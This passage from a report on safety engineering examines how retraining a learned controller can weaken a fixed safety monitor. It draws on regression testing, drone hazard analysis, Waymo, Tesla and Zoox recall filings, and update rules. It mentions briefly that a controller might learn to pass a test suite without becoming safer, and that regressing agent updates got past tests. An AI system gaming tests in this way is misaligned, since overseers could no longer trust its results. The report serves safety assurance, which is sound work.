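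### Regression suites and hazard analysis

A regression suite is a stored set of tests that every new version has to pass. It is good at detecting the return of an old failure, but a retrained controller may fail somewhere that the suite doesn't test.

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies test suites for AI agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions and tools. The underlying model's weights don't change, so this is only a partial parallel to retraining a controller. The tests come from an agent's past successes and failures, and the system accepts an update only if it passes. The agent can try to repair an update that fails. When the tests stayed fixed during repairs, 9% of regressing versions got through, compared with 24% when the tests were based on the proposed update.

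The suites also became outdated. By the end of the experiment, they still protected 78% of the behaviors they had protected at the start. Permanently keeping the most important tests raised this to 91%.

Even a reliable suite can't detect changes in behavior it doesn't test. Yi and colleagues estimate that their suites protected 71% to 89% of old tasks, depending on how they maintained the suites. In the worst case, an update could therefore break the remaining 11% to 29% and still pass.

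For a car, developers could build a permanent test suite from every scenario that ever changed from safe to accident, and search again after each retraining. They should also keep some scenarios out of training. Otherwise, the controller might learn to pass the suite without becoming safer elsewhere.

Hazard analysis can help identify what else to test. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) repeat this analysis between rounds of training. They divide a mission into phases and ask how the controller's actions could cause harm in each one. For example, the controller might fail to avoid an obstacle, react too late or turn too little. They then test it under increasingly difficult conditions.

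They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree. It always succeeded in calm air and a light breeze, but only 95% of the time at a wind speed of 4.5 meters per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. They concluded that the drone was safe in winds up to 4.5 meters per second. The evidence for this is weak, because they appear to have flown the drone only about 20 times at each wind speed. By the rule of three, even 20 perfect flights would be compatible with a failure rate of about 15%.

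The team planned further training with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but didn't report the results, so it is unknown whether the extra training made the drone worse at anything it used to do well.

### Cheaper warning signs

Before running a full set of simulations, developers can feed recorded observations to both checkpoints and compare the resulting actions, using the policy-change measure from the churn experiments. They should focus on situations near the monitor's blind spots, such as driving beside a parked van, where a small change might matter more than a large change on an empty highway.

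In the earlier example, the emergency brake could stop for a pedestrian 8 meters ahead only if the car was going 33 km/h or slower. If the new checkpoint passes parked vans at 35 km/h instead of 30, the change is small but takes the car past the brake's limit. Developers could record how often each checkpoint exceeds such limits, even in trips that end safely. Cars exceed these limits much more often than they have accidents, so developers need fewer runs to detect a change.

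These are only warning signs. As with VeryDiff, comparing single decisions misses small differences that add up, and a checkpoint that drives faster past vans may also have become better at braking for pedestrians. The churn experiments don't show how well changes in actions predict a loss of coverage.

A smaller set of paired tests can also give an early warning. Zhang and colleagues selected 800 of their 8,000 pairs in advance, and the success rates and losses on this subset were within 2.4 percentage points of the full results for every controller. A subset of this size would be enough to detect a large decline but not a rare new accident.

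### Checking the simulator against the road

Simulator errors that affect both checkpoints equally largely cancel out in a paired comparison, but other errors favor one checkpoint. For example, if simulated pedestrians always stop at the curb when a car approaches, a controller trained in the simulator may learn that it doesn't need to slow down. The new checkpoint would then look safe in the simulator but be dangerous on the road.

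The monitor can also perform differently outside the simulator. Heavy rain can scatter a real lidar's pulses, and worn brakes take longer to stop the car. A failure that the monitor catches in the simulator could therefore cause an accident on the road.

Developers can repeat some scenarios on a test track with dummy pedestrians and cyclists. They should choose scenarios from every cell of the table. If they repeat only those in which the new checkpoint crashed in simulation, they may find that some of the crashes were false warnings, but they won't discover crashes that the simulator missed.

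## Update records and safety rules for deployed systems

Failures that get past testing sometimes appear in public records. In the United States, companies have to report safety defects in their vehicles and driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They describe the fault, the affected software and how they found the fault, and occasionally they trace it to a particular update. As of December 2026, none of these reports appears to show a fixed monitor losing coverage because developers retrained the controller, but some show updates causing new failures on public roads.

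### Waymo cars that drove past school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature that made them get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off. The fault came from combining the old feature with the new predictions, much as a fixed monitor can lose coverage when it is used with a new controller.

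The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo rolled out a fix between November 5 and 17, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 cars. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

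Waymo named no separate safety monitor in the filing and said only that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses. A monitor that intervenes only when a collision is close would not have stopped a car on a clear road, even though passing there was illegal and could have put a child at risk. The filing doesn't include a count of cars that braked for a child during these passes, so we can't tell whether a monitor prevented any accidents.

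The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis passing school buses, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 about its software updates, but some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, so the count doesn't settle whether the fix worked.

Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, well after the rollout. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car had stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and attributed the pass to an error in that remote assistance, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*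 (2026). The immediate cause was a person's mistake rather than the August update, though from the outside the failure looked the same as in the autumn.

### Tesla's false emergency braking

In October 2021, Tesla sent drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta an update that disrupted emergency braking. Tesla explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) that the update could break the connection between two onboard chips when a car came out of a low-power mode. The neural networks that processed video on one of the chips then ran inconsistently and sometimes got the speeds of other vehicles wrong, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking when there was no danger.

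Customers began reporting false alarms the next morning. Within hours, Tesla stopped the rollout. On cars that already had the update, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, and Tesla released a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the problem and knew of no crashes.

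The case is relevant, even though it did not involve retraining, because the emergency brake depended on learned components and on hardware that an update could disturb. Tesla blamed the broken connection, and the networks' weights may not have changed. The laser-based brake from the driving study would not have depended on those video networks.

The stopgap also had a drawback, because switching off a car's emergency brake prevents false alarms but leaves the car without that protection until someone turns the brake back on.

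Tesla's fault was discovered much faster than Waymo's. False braking sets off a chime and a message and jolts everyone in the car, so drivers notice it immediately. It is easier to miss a car that stops for a school bus and then moves off too early. An increase in failures that the monitor doesn't cover could be even harder to notice, because it might consist of a few extra crashes of different kinds.

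### What the filings leave out

Waymo's filing describes "changes to the method for predicting" what others will do. That could mean a retrained network, a new kind of network or new hand-written rules. The filings rarely name a training method, so even when a company blames an update, outsiders may not know whether it involved retraining.

Many filings don't identify an update. Waymo recalled its software twice in 2026, once because cars could enter flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and once because they could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Each recall covers about four years of software, going back to March 2022, and Waymo left the section on the cause blank in both reports. Each fault may have been there from the beginning, or a later release may have introduced it, so neither recall can count as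 evidence of a regression.

Near-misses are also scarce in these records. Zoox, another robotaxi company, reported some in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Between late August and early December 2025, it found 62 cases in which its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. None led to a collision. Zoox released a partial fix on November 7, but it didn't say how many cases came before and after the fix or give the distance driven, so readers can't calculate whether the rate fell.

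To detect a loss of coverage, outsiders would need to know the distance driven, the number of accidents and the number of accidents the monitor prevented for each software release. Even the company has difficulty obtaining the last figure, because it has to reconstruct each intervention in a simulator to find out whether the controller would have crashed without the monitor.

A recall also requires a defect that someone can describe, such as a car stopping for a school bus but moving off too early. Retraining might make many kinds of failure slightly harder for the monitor to catch, which would lead to more accidents but perhaps no single defect that could prompt a recall. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that coverage rarely falls in practice.

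### What developers have to reassess

A recall happens after the public has been exposed to a fault. Rules on software changes determine what a company must check before releasing an update, and they differ in how much of the system they cover.

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates. For each update, the carmaker must identify how the updated system interacts with others and assess whether the update affects any approved system or anything else the car needs to operate safely. The carmaker has to consider the changed part and whatever it affects, but doesn't have to reassess the whole car each time.

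This kind of check could easily miss a loss of coverage, because retraining the controller leaves the emergency brake itself unchanged. In the UN approval test for emergency brakes in cars, a car drives toward standard targets at set speeds. The test doesn't depend on how the learned controller drives, so the brake would pass exactly as before, and a carmaker might sincerely conclude that the update doesn't affect it.

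The UN's vehicle standards forum also approved rules specifically for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

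According to a session report on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. The other text, a global technical regulation, requires a safety case showing that the automated system can perform the entire driving task safely, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

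A safety case for the entire driving task is broader than a check on one updated part, but a manufacturer could still base it partly on an outdated figure for the monitor's coverage. Monitoring after release might reveal the error, especially if manufacturers reported accidents and monitor interventions separately for each software version.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles, deals with retraining more directly. It calls for developers to re-evaluate their safety argument while vehicles are in use, and it covers revalidating and reapproving retrained AI systems. It focuses mainly on the AI system but addresses vehicle-level risks. Revalidating only the retrained controller would therefore not be enough if the vehicle's safety also depended on a monitor.

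The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will retrain and test the device, and what effects it expects. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In its guidance, the agency recommends considering the combined effect of all the changes and how each one affects the whole device, including its other software and hardware.

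For an insulin pump with a learned dosing controller and a fixed cutoff, such a plan should discuss how retraining could affect the cutoff's usefulness. But the manufacturer writes the plan before retraining, when nobody can know the cutoff's new coverage. The plan would protect patients only if it required the manufacturer to test each retrained controller together with the cutoff. The guidance is not legally binding.

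Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment applies to the AI system, not only to the part that changed. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial.

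To decide whether retraining affects compliance, a provider may first have to test whether the monitor still works well with the new controller. A provider who assumes that coverage is unchanged could decide that no new assessment is needed. It may also be unclear whether a simple, non-learning monitor is part of the "AI system" or a separate component of the product. For cars, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the EU's vehicle approval laws.

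### Whether joint reassessment costs too much

Terrosi and colleagues recommend joint testing after every retraining, which goes further than analysis of what a change might affect. Established practice for safety-critical systems, they explain, is to change as little as possible and to document every change so that engineers can check it. Retraining is frequent and leaves no such documentation. An engineer can work out which functions are affected from a list of edited lines of code, but can't tell from a list of millions of altered weights whether the car will now pass parked vans faster.

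Developers may object that testing the controller and monitor together at every release is impractical. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a week of discussions among researchers and industrial engineers. The participants said that evaluating safety cases has traditionally been slow and highly manual, while companies release new versions of autonomous systems quickly. They hoped for tools that would identify which parts of a safety case a change affects, so that engineers could update it step by step. But safety cases have no standard structure, and experts disagree about whether software should analyze them or whether they are mainly a way for people to communicate.

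Delaying a fix can also be dangerous. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on October 30 and began installing it six days later. Tesla's fix came less than two days after the faulty release. If a rule had required a month of joint testing first, the companies would have had to leave cars with known faults on the road or restrict their use in the meantime.

However, a quick fix can introduce a worse fault. NHTSA traced a brake defect in some Volvo plug-in hybrids and electric cars to an earlier over-the-air fix for rearview cameras. In certain driving modes, a car that coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds could lose its brakes. Nothing in NHTSA's notice suggests that a learned controller was involved, but the case shows why it is risky to check only the part an update is meant to repair.

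While it works on a fix, a company can also return to the old checkpoint, which restores a combination it has already tested, provided nothing else has changed. It can also keep the car out of situations where it fails. After a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas in April 2025, the company paused its driverless service. Two days later, it had established that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed service in lower-speed areas while it worked on a fix, according to its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Austin's school district had similarly asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were traveling to and from school.

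When developers test a controller in a simulator, testing the monitor too takes little extra computation. To measure coverage, they need to replay only the runs in which the controller crashed. If it crashed in 1 run out of 1,000, the replays would increase the number of runs by 0.1%. Checking for false alarms would require replaying safe runs too, but a sample of them might be enough.

Collecting enough failures is the larger expense. Even if the monitor caught ten out of ten controller failures, its true coverage could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. A developer who had assumed 99% might have 26 times as many accidents as expected. Track tests with real sensors and brakes cost more than simulation, and people still have to review the results.

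Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss reducing this burden with evidence from the road. Some companies extrapolate from miles driven without a crash, but the calculation is simplest if every car runs the same software, which may not be true. The participants also pointed out that a manufacturer might dismiss a crash because the next version had fixed the fault. If the manufacturer still counted the old version's safe miles, its evidence would be biased in favor of the new version.

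One proposal is to treat the safety case as a starting estimate and update it with data from deployed vehicles. Developers could monitor the overall accident rate and individual claims, such as the claim that an emergency brake prevents at least 80% of the controller's crashes. After each release, the company could reconstruct the brake's interventions and check whether the claim still held. This would cost less than a full test campaign, but the public would be exposed to the new checkpoint while the company collected the evidence.

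Developers could instead run a small set of joint tests after every retraining, concentrated on the monitor's known weak spots, and save the full assessment for major changes. But it can be hard to tell which changes are major. Waymo's August update changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior, and it caused some of the cars to drive past stopped school buses. A developer who judged updates by their purpose might not have tested for that.
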